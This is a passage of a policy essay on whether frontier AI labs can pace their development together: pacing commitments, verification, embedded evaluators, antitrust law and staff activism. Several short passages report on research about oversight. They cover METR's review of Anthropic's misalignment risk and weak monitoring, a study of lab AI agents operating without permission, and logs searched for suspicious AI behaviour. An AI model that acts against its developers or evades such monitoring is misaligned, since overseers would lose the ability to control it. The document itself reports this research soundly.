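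If every lab had a clause like OpenAI's, one lab weakening its safeguards could lead the others to weaken theirs. Suppose five labs have safeguards that rate 80 on a scale of 100, and one lab drops to 30. The other four could each drop to 31 and still be more protective than the first. Each would also have to show that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it would judge that for itself. Suppose the first lab alone creates a 10 percent chance of disaster, and each of the others would independently add a 1 percent chance. Each could call its own contribution small, but together the four would raise the risk from 10 to 13.5 percent.

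A lab can also use such a clause as a pretext, as Edmund Randolph thought states in the 1780s used other states' failure to pay. OpenAI must confirm the facts and announce the change, which makes this harder. Similarly, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals make the world dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision. Anthropic must also address how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. A lab can still loosen its standards under these rules, but it is harder to do so quietly.

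OpenAI's clause for loosening its standards also takes less evidence to trigger than Anthropic's clause for tightening its own. OpenAI can relax its standards if a single rival is careless. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals applies only if it has strong evidence about every rival with highly capable models. If there are four such rivals, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of providing strong evidence, there is only a 41 percent chance that the promise applies.

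### Slowing down if others do

A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a certain way if named others verifiably do the same. Anthropic came close to making one in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by its research institute about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic thinks the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic also expects to slow down if others near the frontier verifiably do so. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and the essay doesn't commit Anthropic to when or how much it would slow down.

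According to a Fudan University summary, the institute thought that one lab pausing alone would achieve much less. A meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", according to a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. This condition protects Anthropic from slowing down while a serious competitor races. It also lets any one of those labs prevent the condition from being met, as under a unanimity rule.

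Two labs with conditional commitments can both race without breaking their word, because each is waiting for the other to slow down first. They could agree on a starting date, or slow down in stages, with each cutting its research computing by 10 percent, checking that the other has done the same, and then cutting again. With stages, a lab that went first would lose only a little if its rival didn't follow.

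Both methods depend on someone checking. In the stag hunt, a lab should pace if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose an independent evaluator clears pacing labs 95 percent of the time but sometimes also clears a lab that is secretly racing. The less the labs trusted each other to begin with, the rarer those false clearances must be for a lab to be sure enough to pace.

| Chance that the rival is pacing, before any check | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
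|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of secret racers the evaluator can miss** | about 5% | about 12% | about 20% | about 47% |

If each lab thinks there is an even chance that the other is pacing, a mediocre inspection is enough. If they think the chance is only one in ten, the evaluator has to catch about 95 percent of cheats. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a perfect inspection is not enough unless the other labs respond to what it finds.

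### What an inspector would need to see

Inspectors would first have to know about every large training run. Labs can conceal these runs, as Anthropic acknowledged in its essay, according to Particle News. Inspectors would also need to see every stage of training. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's November delay covered different stages, and a lab could comply with a limit on one stage and move its researchers and chips to another.

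A lab can also delay a model's release while its own researchers use it to build the next one. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic had not released its most capable model. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Unreleased models make that much harder to believe. When analysts added the most recent ones, their estimate of Anthropic's pace rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. A rival without access to internal models would therefore underestimate how fast Anthropic was moving.

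Computing power is hard to monitor partly because the infrastructure is so large, as Scientific American notes. Counting a lab's chips also shows only how much computing it could do, not what the computing is for, because the same chips can do research or serve customers. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and says 60 percent serve customers. If it secretly moves 10,000 of the customer-serving chips to research, its research computing grows by a quarter while its chip count stays the same.

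Even an accurate limit on computing power would not cover better methods. A footnote in Anthropic's policy gives the example of a lab that triples its computing power in a year and also becomes three times as efficient at using it, for a combined ninefold increase. If an agreement froze computing power, the lab would still make a threefold gain from efficiency.

Some of the records an inspector would need may soon exist. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. An evaluator with access to the logs could also check whether the lab was keeping a promise to pace its development. That check would depend on the quality of the logs, which the lab itself would keep.

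### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators are meant to provide this kind of access. Amodei wants them to check that a lab keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. They would examine the lab's training process as well as its finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, though, while a lab can invite evaluators on its own terms.

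By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to embedded evaluators. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have done so, although the White House Accord requires all three to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. An auditor who visits to check a list of controls would see less than an evaluator who works inside the lab.

Mowshowitz praises both commitments but writes that the labs are not giving evaluators the full access of an employee. He thinks the main obstacle is intellectual property, which makes full access expensive and inconvenient even for a well-meaning lab. Labs also limit what many of their own staff can see, so "employee-like" access could mean several different things. Anthropic used to promise its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has promised them to at least 200 employees.

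Evaluators also need to be independent of the lab. Anthropic's policy sets rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports, who have a narrower job than embedded evaluators. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers must not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

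The policy requires a full review of this kind if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The Trust can request a review of all or part of a report even if these conditions aren't met, and the reviews it requests may be private. Reviews outside these rules can have different terms, as METR's work at Anthropic did.

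### What METR could establish at Anthropic

In October 2026, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, which covered its models as of 15 July.

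Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

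The internal report lowered the reviewers' opinion, which is good evidence that access matters. But because they saw only the report, they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but could not check whether it had left anything out. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the changes METR made after Anthropic's comments did not affect METR's conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second project, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw training data on several stages of model development, the division of computing power between them, test scores for unreleased models and internal forecasts, and it interviewed staff. This list comes from METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. From this project, METR estimated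 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. The terms let METR disclose the cuts and say whether its conclusions depended on the removed evidence. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

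In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' assessment and went further. She thought Anthropic had already reached the "dramatic acceleration" that its policy uses to help define a highly capable model. If she is right, Anthropic's rules on outside review and some of its commitments about competitors could apply. METR could disagree publicly but could not overrule Anthropic.

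Outside review can change what a lab publishes. METR wrote two versions of its May 2026 review because it expected Anthropic to revise its previous risk report and assessed both the original and the planned changes.

### Why rivals need a different kind of assurance

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to limit how fast they develop AI. OpenAI would want to know whether Anthropic was keeping to the agreed speed. It could not have learned this from METR's October review, which assessed whether Anthropic's models were likely to cause a catastrophe, because a lab with excellent safeguards could still be developing AI faster than agreed. METR's November assessment does measure speed, but it would not have reassured OpenAI, because it found that Anthropic was accelerating.

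Rivals also need assurance in time to act on it. METR published its October review 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covered, and its review of automated research 113 days after. If the leading labs are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, a rival that waited for either review could have lost its position before reading it. As the repeated game showed, restraint is harder to sustain the longer cheating goes undetected. Embedded evaluators could report much sooner if the lab allows it.

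The information that would best reassure a rival may also help it go faster. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish used this argument to defend the cuts to METR's assessment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would risk giving others a roadmap. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to share.

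Evaluators could avoid part of this problem by publishing less detail and firmer answers. An evaluator might report only whether a lab had stayed within an agreed limit, just as the cartonboard cartel's Swiss accountants reported industry totals without revealing any one firm's sales. The same evaluator could do this at several labs. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR describes a pilot it ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI. The pilot studied the risk that AI agents inside the labs might start operating without permission, so it is a precedent for giving an evaluator access to several rivals but not for measuring their speed.

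An evaluator can give a one-word answer only if there is a limit that every lab measures in the same way, and the labs don't have one yet. OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, is hard to compare between companies. Rivals would also have to trust the evaluator completely, because they couldn't see the evidence behind its answer.

Even a trusted report covers only what a lab has done so far. A lab that planned to break an agreement could first end its evaluators' access and claim to be protecting its secrets. The labs could agree in advance to treat any loss of access as a breach, so that expelling the evaluators would warn rivals as clearly as a bad report. They would also have to decide what they were willing to do in response to a breach.

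## Does competition law block binding agreements, and could a statute replace them?

Even if rival labs agreed on how to punish breaches of a pacing deal, a US court might find the deal itself illegal. Under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors because they often leave customers worse off. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints, and they have two tests for identifying these.

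Some agreements, such as deals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. Most US antitrust cases fall under this test, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

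A joint pause is on its face a deal among competitors to stop making something, so a court might condemn it outright. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the labs could also lose under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition is good for the public.

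In their defence, the labs could point out that courts sometimes decline to condemn an arrangement outright when they have little experience of it, or when a product couldn't exist without some agreement, as with the rules of a sports league. They could also distinguish an AI disaster from a badly designed bridge that a client chose to buy cheaply, because the disaster would mostly harm people who never bought anything from a lab. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause that follows a failed safety test. No US court appears to have ruled on the point.

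### From shared findings to penalties

| What the labs agree to do | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|
| **Share safety findings** | Low risk if they leave out prices, costs and release plans |
| **Use common tests** | Usually the rule of reason |
| **Limit training jointly** | Possibly illegal per se |
| **Punish a member that breaks ranks** | Possibly illegal per se, and strong evidence of an agreement |

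In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, said that companies sharing technical details of cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports is similar, but that talks about release dates, training budgets and the pace of development carry more legal risk. Labs would need that information to verify a pacing deal. An independent evaluator could keep it private, but a court might not accept this as a sufficient safeguard, because Swiss accountants did much the same for the cartonboard cartel.

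Labs that agree on common tests run fairly little antitrust risk. Congress has told courts to apply the rule of reason to standards bodies whose procedures are open and balance different interests. A Standards Authority that three labs ran for themselves might not qualify for that treatment. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on the market. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be one reason for that limit.

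The legal risk of a joint pause depends on how firmly the labs commit to it. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the other labs should pause similar work too. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little for a court to object to. If the labs sign a contract with each other, the risk is considerable. Each lab could instead sign a contract with the same auditor, who would tell them all to pause if one lab's model failed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* considers this easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still restrict other labs' output.

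An agreement's wording also affects its legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that a court would see a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each lab sets its own timetable. The second promise is legally safer because it doesn't limit the labs' speed.

Enforcing an agreement with penalties can also break competition law. In the 1930s American dress designers formed a guild whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild audited its members' books, fined those who broke the boycott and ran its own tribunals. The Supreme Court ruled against it in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), even though the designers said they were only fighting piracy. An AI coalition that inspected its members, fined them and refused to deal with outsiders would look much like that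 guild. By contrast, stockbrokers could refuse to give outsiders their usual discounts, but only because Congress had authorised it.

### What legal risk does to cohesion

Felstead points out that commitment, verification and consequences for defection make a pause likely to hold but would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

Legal risk can stop labs from signing an agreement that would otherwise benefit both, as the first prisoner's dilemma between two labs shows. Each lab got 2 if both paced and 0 if both raced, and a penalty of 1.5 on racing was enough to keep both pacing. Suppose an agreement with that penalty has a 25 percent chance of losing in court, which would reduce each lab's payoff by 10. The expected reduction is 2.5, more than the 2 each lab gains from pacing, so neither signs. They could sign a pledge without a penalty at almost no legal risk, but then both would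 race. If the chance of losing fell to 5 percent, the expected reduction would be only 0.5, and both would sign. The break-even chance is 20 percent.

Labs can't easily estimate this legal risk. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and they can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies involved. Google has more money than most of its rivals and would be an obvious target, so its lawyers may be the hardest to persuade to accept an agreement. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal agencies don't object. The prospect of years in court may deter a lab from joining an agreement that the courts would have upheld.

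### The argument over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk to them, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

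The two companies were partly talking about different things. Lehane is probably right about conversations on tests and vulnerabilities, and most of what Altman offered was work that OpenAI can do alone. Amodei's plan also included limits on the rate of progress, which carry the most legal risk. But a waiver for conversations would not cover those limits, because it would let labs discuss them but not agree to them.

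Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by early October AI companies had gone further and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said, as his personal opinion, that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, because regulation keeps newcomers out and an exemption lets the established firms stop competing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

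Other current and former officials were friendlier to cooperation but also saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, but also that AI firms don't need to coordinate to make safe products. These statements offer little reassurance to a lab that wants to agree with other labs on a pace of development, since some of the people who say it needs no exemption don't think it should make such an agreement.

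For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the 1978 engineers' case may bar courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. A third wanted regulation in advance, saying the leading developers had shown they could not be relied on. The Chamber gives no count of the answers, so they are better read as a range of arguments than as a poll.

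### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's AI company (named in the suit as SpaceXAI) in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

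The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The plaintiffs also don't object to the labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, and US law generally protects joint lobbying.

To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and courts don't normally infer one just because rivals do similar things at the same time. The plaintiffs rely mainly on the public statements of 12 September, in which Musk set out no policy and Hassabis said the details needed work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they trace the coordination to a July statement about "intense competitive pressure". Those words come from the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed as individuals. It may also be hard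 to show that subscribers lost anything because, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The case was still at an early stage in mid-November. SpaceXAI had asked to split off from the other defendants and go to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the companies agreed to anything.

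The suit looks weak as long as the labs' statements remain vague. A signed agreement with inspections, fines and a limit on development speed would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

The labs also face legal pressure to stop. On 12 November several nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

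### Guidance, review letters and exemptions

The quickest remedy is new guidance. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They are now working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and these could state when the agencies would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. Guidance only describes how the agencies will use their own discretion. Courts may find it persuasive, but it would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

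A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which replies with its view of how antitrust law applies. This suits a fixed plan, such as a shared testing centre, better than it would suit a pacing deal, because AI develops quickly and the labs might need a new letter each time they changed the limits. Private plaintiffs could also still sue, because the letter doesn't bind them.

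Only Congress can rule out private suits, and two existing laws offer models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes extending it to temporary limits that respond to a specific danger and can be reviewed by officials. A 2015 cybersecurity law goes further by exempting companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. It would be a good model for sharing safety findings, but it doesn't cover agreements about the speed of AI development.

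Encouragement from the White House would not give labs immunity from competition law. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices, and the court held that this did not make them immune. The same reasoning would apply to labs that met under the White House Accord and agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

An exemption could also make a pacing deal enforceable, since courts won't enforce an illegal contract. A lab that broke a lawful contract might have to pay damages, which is the kind of penalty needed to solve a prisoner's dilemma. But an exemption would not require any lab to sign. It would also be hard to write without protecting ordinary cartels, and Congress might take years to correct a mistake.

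European law raises similar problems, though its rules differ. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those that bring technical or economic progress, share the benefit with consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. The EU's general exemption for joint research usually doesn't cover limits on output. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Labs don't need an agreement with one another to do work that the Act already requires.

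### Amodei's five principles

A US law that ordered labs to pause at a certain danger level would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also address free riding among US labs, since Meta and xAI could not opt out and each lab would know that its American rivals faced the same penalties. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

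Amodei outlined such a law in November, which would first require risk assessments. California already requires some for commercially released models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei's version would apply before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. Mowshowitz supports the idea but expects a lab could satisfy the rule on paper. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its own policy.

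The second principle is independent testing, backed by a government power to block unsafe models. The third is to make embedded evaluators compulsory, so a lab could no longer end their access when it wanted to hide something.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next one, which would give people time to study it. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself but exempts safety work.

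The comparison makes sense because a fixed wait slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. The table assumes that each model does all the research for the next, and that this research can't begin until the wait is over.

| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **180 days** | 2.0 models a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| **30 days** | 12.2 models a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

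A 90-day wait cuts the slow loop by a third and the fast one by three quarters. The real effect would be smaller, because a lab could keep working with its previous model during the wait. The rule also limits how often models improve one another, but not how large each improvement is. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short and would still let AI progress speed up dramatically.

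The fifth principle, pacing the frontier, would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. It resembles the pacing profile in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, except that a regulator replaces the rival's threat to race. It also requires someone who can tell whether a model is safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can yet do this reliably, and fear that labs would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid case-by-case judgement by banning superintelligent AI permanently and pausing advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive regulation.

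Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He has promised to make the legislation a priority. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes much of the essay but says that Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Bullock suggests that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic backs it. This is a fair test, because supporting a law that could stop Anthropic from releasing a model is a much bigger commitment than publishing an essay.

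### Who would write the rules?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has support among smaller companies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a small group of "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes a similar case about the White House Accord, whose text allows it to be written into law later. The signatories already have most of the safety teams and board committees the accord describes, while smaller firms and open-weight developers would have to build them from scratch.

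Suppose compliance costs any company $50 million a year. A lab with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, and a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A law can spare start-ups this burden by exempting smaller firms. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just at that threshold, $50 million would be 10 percent of revenue, which is still a real obstacle to catching up. Lawmakers could reduce the burden further by having the largest labs pay for the testing.

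Exempting companies by size would leave a gap, because a small company can sometimes build a dangerous model. A rule based on what a model can do would cover that company, but would also bring back the loss of competition that worries Gomez. Lawmakers have to choose how much competition to give up for wider coverage.

Some of Amodei's proposals are also poorly suited to protecting Anthropic. A power to block models and a 90-day wait would affect the leading labs first, since they train the most advanced models. Those labs could still capture the regulator later if it depended on them for staff and expertise. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. Courts, published decisions and limits on officials moving to the labs would help, as they do with other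 regulators, but none is a complete solution.

Ferguson was most suspicious when companies wanted both regulation and an exemption. Labs that asked only for a law would avoid half of his objection. Congress would also make the law in public, so Cohere and the subscribers could argue against it, which they can't do in a private meeting between three labs.

### Labs abroad

An American law could set conditions for any model sold in the United States, including Chinese ones, just as the EU's AI Act covers foreign models on the European market, but it could not stop a lab in China from training a dangerous model there. Amodei says that the leading American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months and both sides advance at the same speed. A law that slowed American labs by a quarter would eliminate the lead in three years, and one that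 halved their speed would do so in 18 months. The lead might last longer if Chinese labs learn from American models, because delays to those models would then slow Chinese labs too.

A treaty with China could close this gap, but Amodei's plan to keep the American lead makes one harder to get, because China has little reason to accept a slower pace meant to keep it behind. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared his September plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

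## What have AI staff achieved by acting together?

Employees of AI labs can act together without a waiver from regulators or a vote in Congress, and they have done so in four prominent cases since 2023. In one, OpenAI's staff won most of their demands within two days. The results of the other three are harder to judge because company leaders or lawmakers were often already moving in the same direction.

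### OpenAI's staff against its board

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

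OpenAI's staff had a large financial interest in Altman's return. The company had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued it at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. If an employee had $1 million of shares to sell and gave the sale a 90 percent chance of going ahead with Altman and a 30 percent chance without him, his return would raise the employee's expected proceeds by $600,000. Many employees also admired Altman or thought the board had acted rashly, so they had reasons besides money to want him back.

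The board had good reason to believe the staff's threat to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had promised a job to anyone who left. It also had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so staff could have carried on with much the same work. Each signature made the threat more serious, because a company can replace 5 percent of its staff, but losing 90 percent would leave the board with little to govern. Some of those who signed may have been bluffing. That December, Business Insider reported that many employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft. Because Altman returned, nobody found out how many would have left.

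Staff pressure very probably changed the outcome, although investors were also pushing for Altman's return. The staff didn't get everything. Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, stayed on the board, and Altman at first returned without a seat on it. Employees who signed ended up losing almost nothing, since their side won.

This is a weak precedent for safety campaigns, because employees who demanded a delay to a profitable model would have to put their consciences ahead of the value of their shares. Later boards also learned from the episode that most of the staff could leave over a decision they dislike, which makes it harder for any board to stop a dangerous project. But this was not simply a case of money prevailing over safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about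 safety or the pace of development had not driven their decision.

### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four worked at OpenAI, seven had left it, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees made up well under 1 percent of its staff, and all four signed anonymously. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

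One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already left OpenAI and refused to sign an exit agreement that barred criticism of the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth as a result, but OpenAI later let former employees keep such shares.

| What the letter demanded | What companies did | What California's SB 53 (2025) does |
|---|---|---|
| **No contracts that forbid or punish criticism about risks** | OpenAI dropped such terms in May 2024, and Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce the ones it had used | Bans contracts that stop certain staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities |
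| **An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts** | OpenAI and Anthropic set up internal channels | Requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel |
| **A culture of open criticism** | Hard for outsiders to check | Nothing |
| **No retaliation against staff who go public after other channels fail** | No lab appears to have promised this | Protects reports to officials and managers, but not to the press |

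OpenAI dropped its contract terms about two weeks before the letter appeared, after the news site Vox had exposed them, so the letter can't have caused that change. SB 53 came more than a year after the letter, but its author, state senator Scott Wiener, was already working on an earlier AI safety bill when the letter came out. Kokotajlo and another signatory, William Saunders, publicly supported that earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. The letter may have helped draw attention to whistleblower protection, but there is no clear evidence that SB 53 would have been different without it. In the EU, rules that protect workers who report breaches of the AI Act began to apply in August 2026, under a general whistleblower law older than the letter.

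These protections do not resolve conflicts like the one at OpenAI in autumn 2026. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings and gave each a different reason. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust without saying what it was, and the Wall Street Journal traced the firings to a leak investigation. Outsiders cannot tell whether the three had done anything that the letter's fourth demand would have covered.

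### Anthropic's red lines

In February 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", while his department negotiated with Google and OpenAI over similar work.

Employees of those two companies responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses and wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the organisers were not affiliated with any AI company and that about half of the first 450 signatories withheld their names, which kept the risk of signing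 low. Almost 400 of the 450 worked at Google. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on the letter, and Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. That would be about 4 percent of the staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, based on their LinkedIn headcounts that July. But the letter was open to all of Google, whose parent company employs around 190,000 people, so the signatories were less than half a percent of everyone who could have signed.

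### What happened when Anthropic held out

On Friday 27 February, Altman told his employees that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, and within hours OpenAI had its own agreement.

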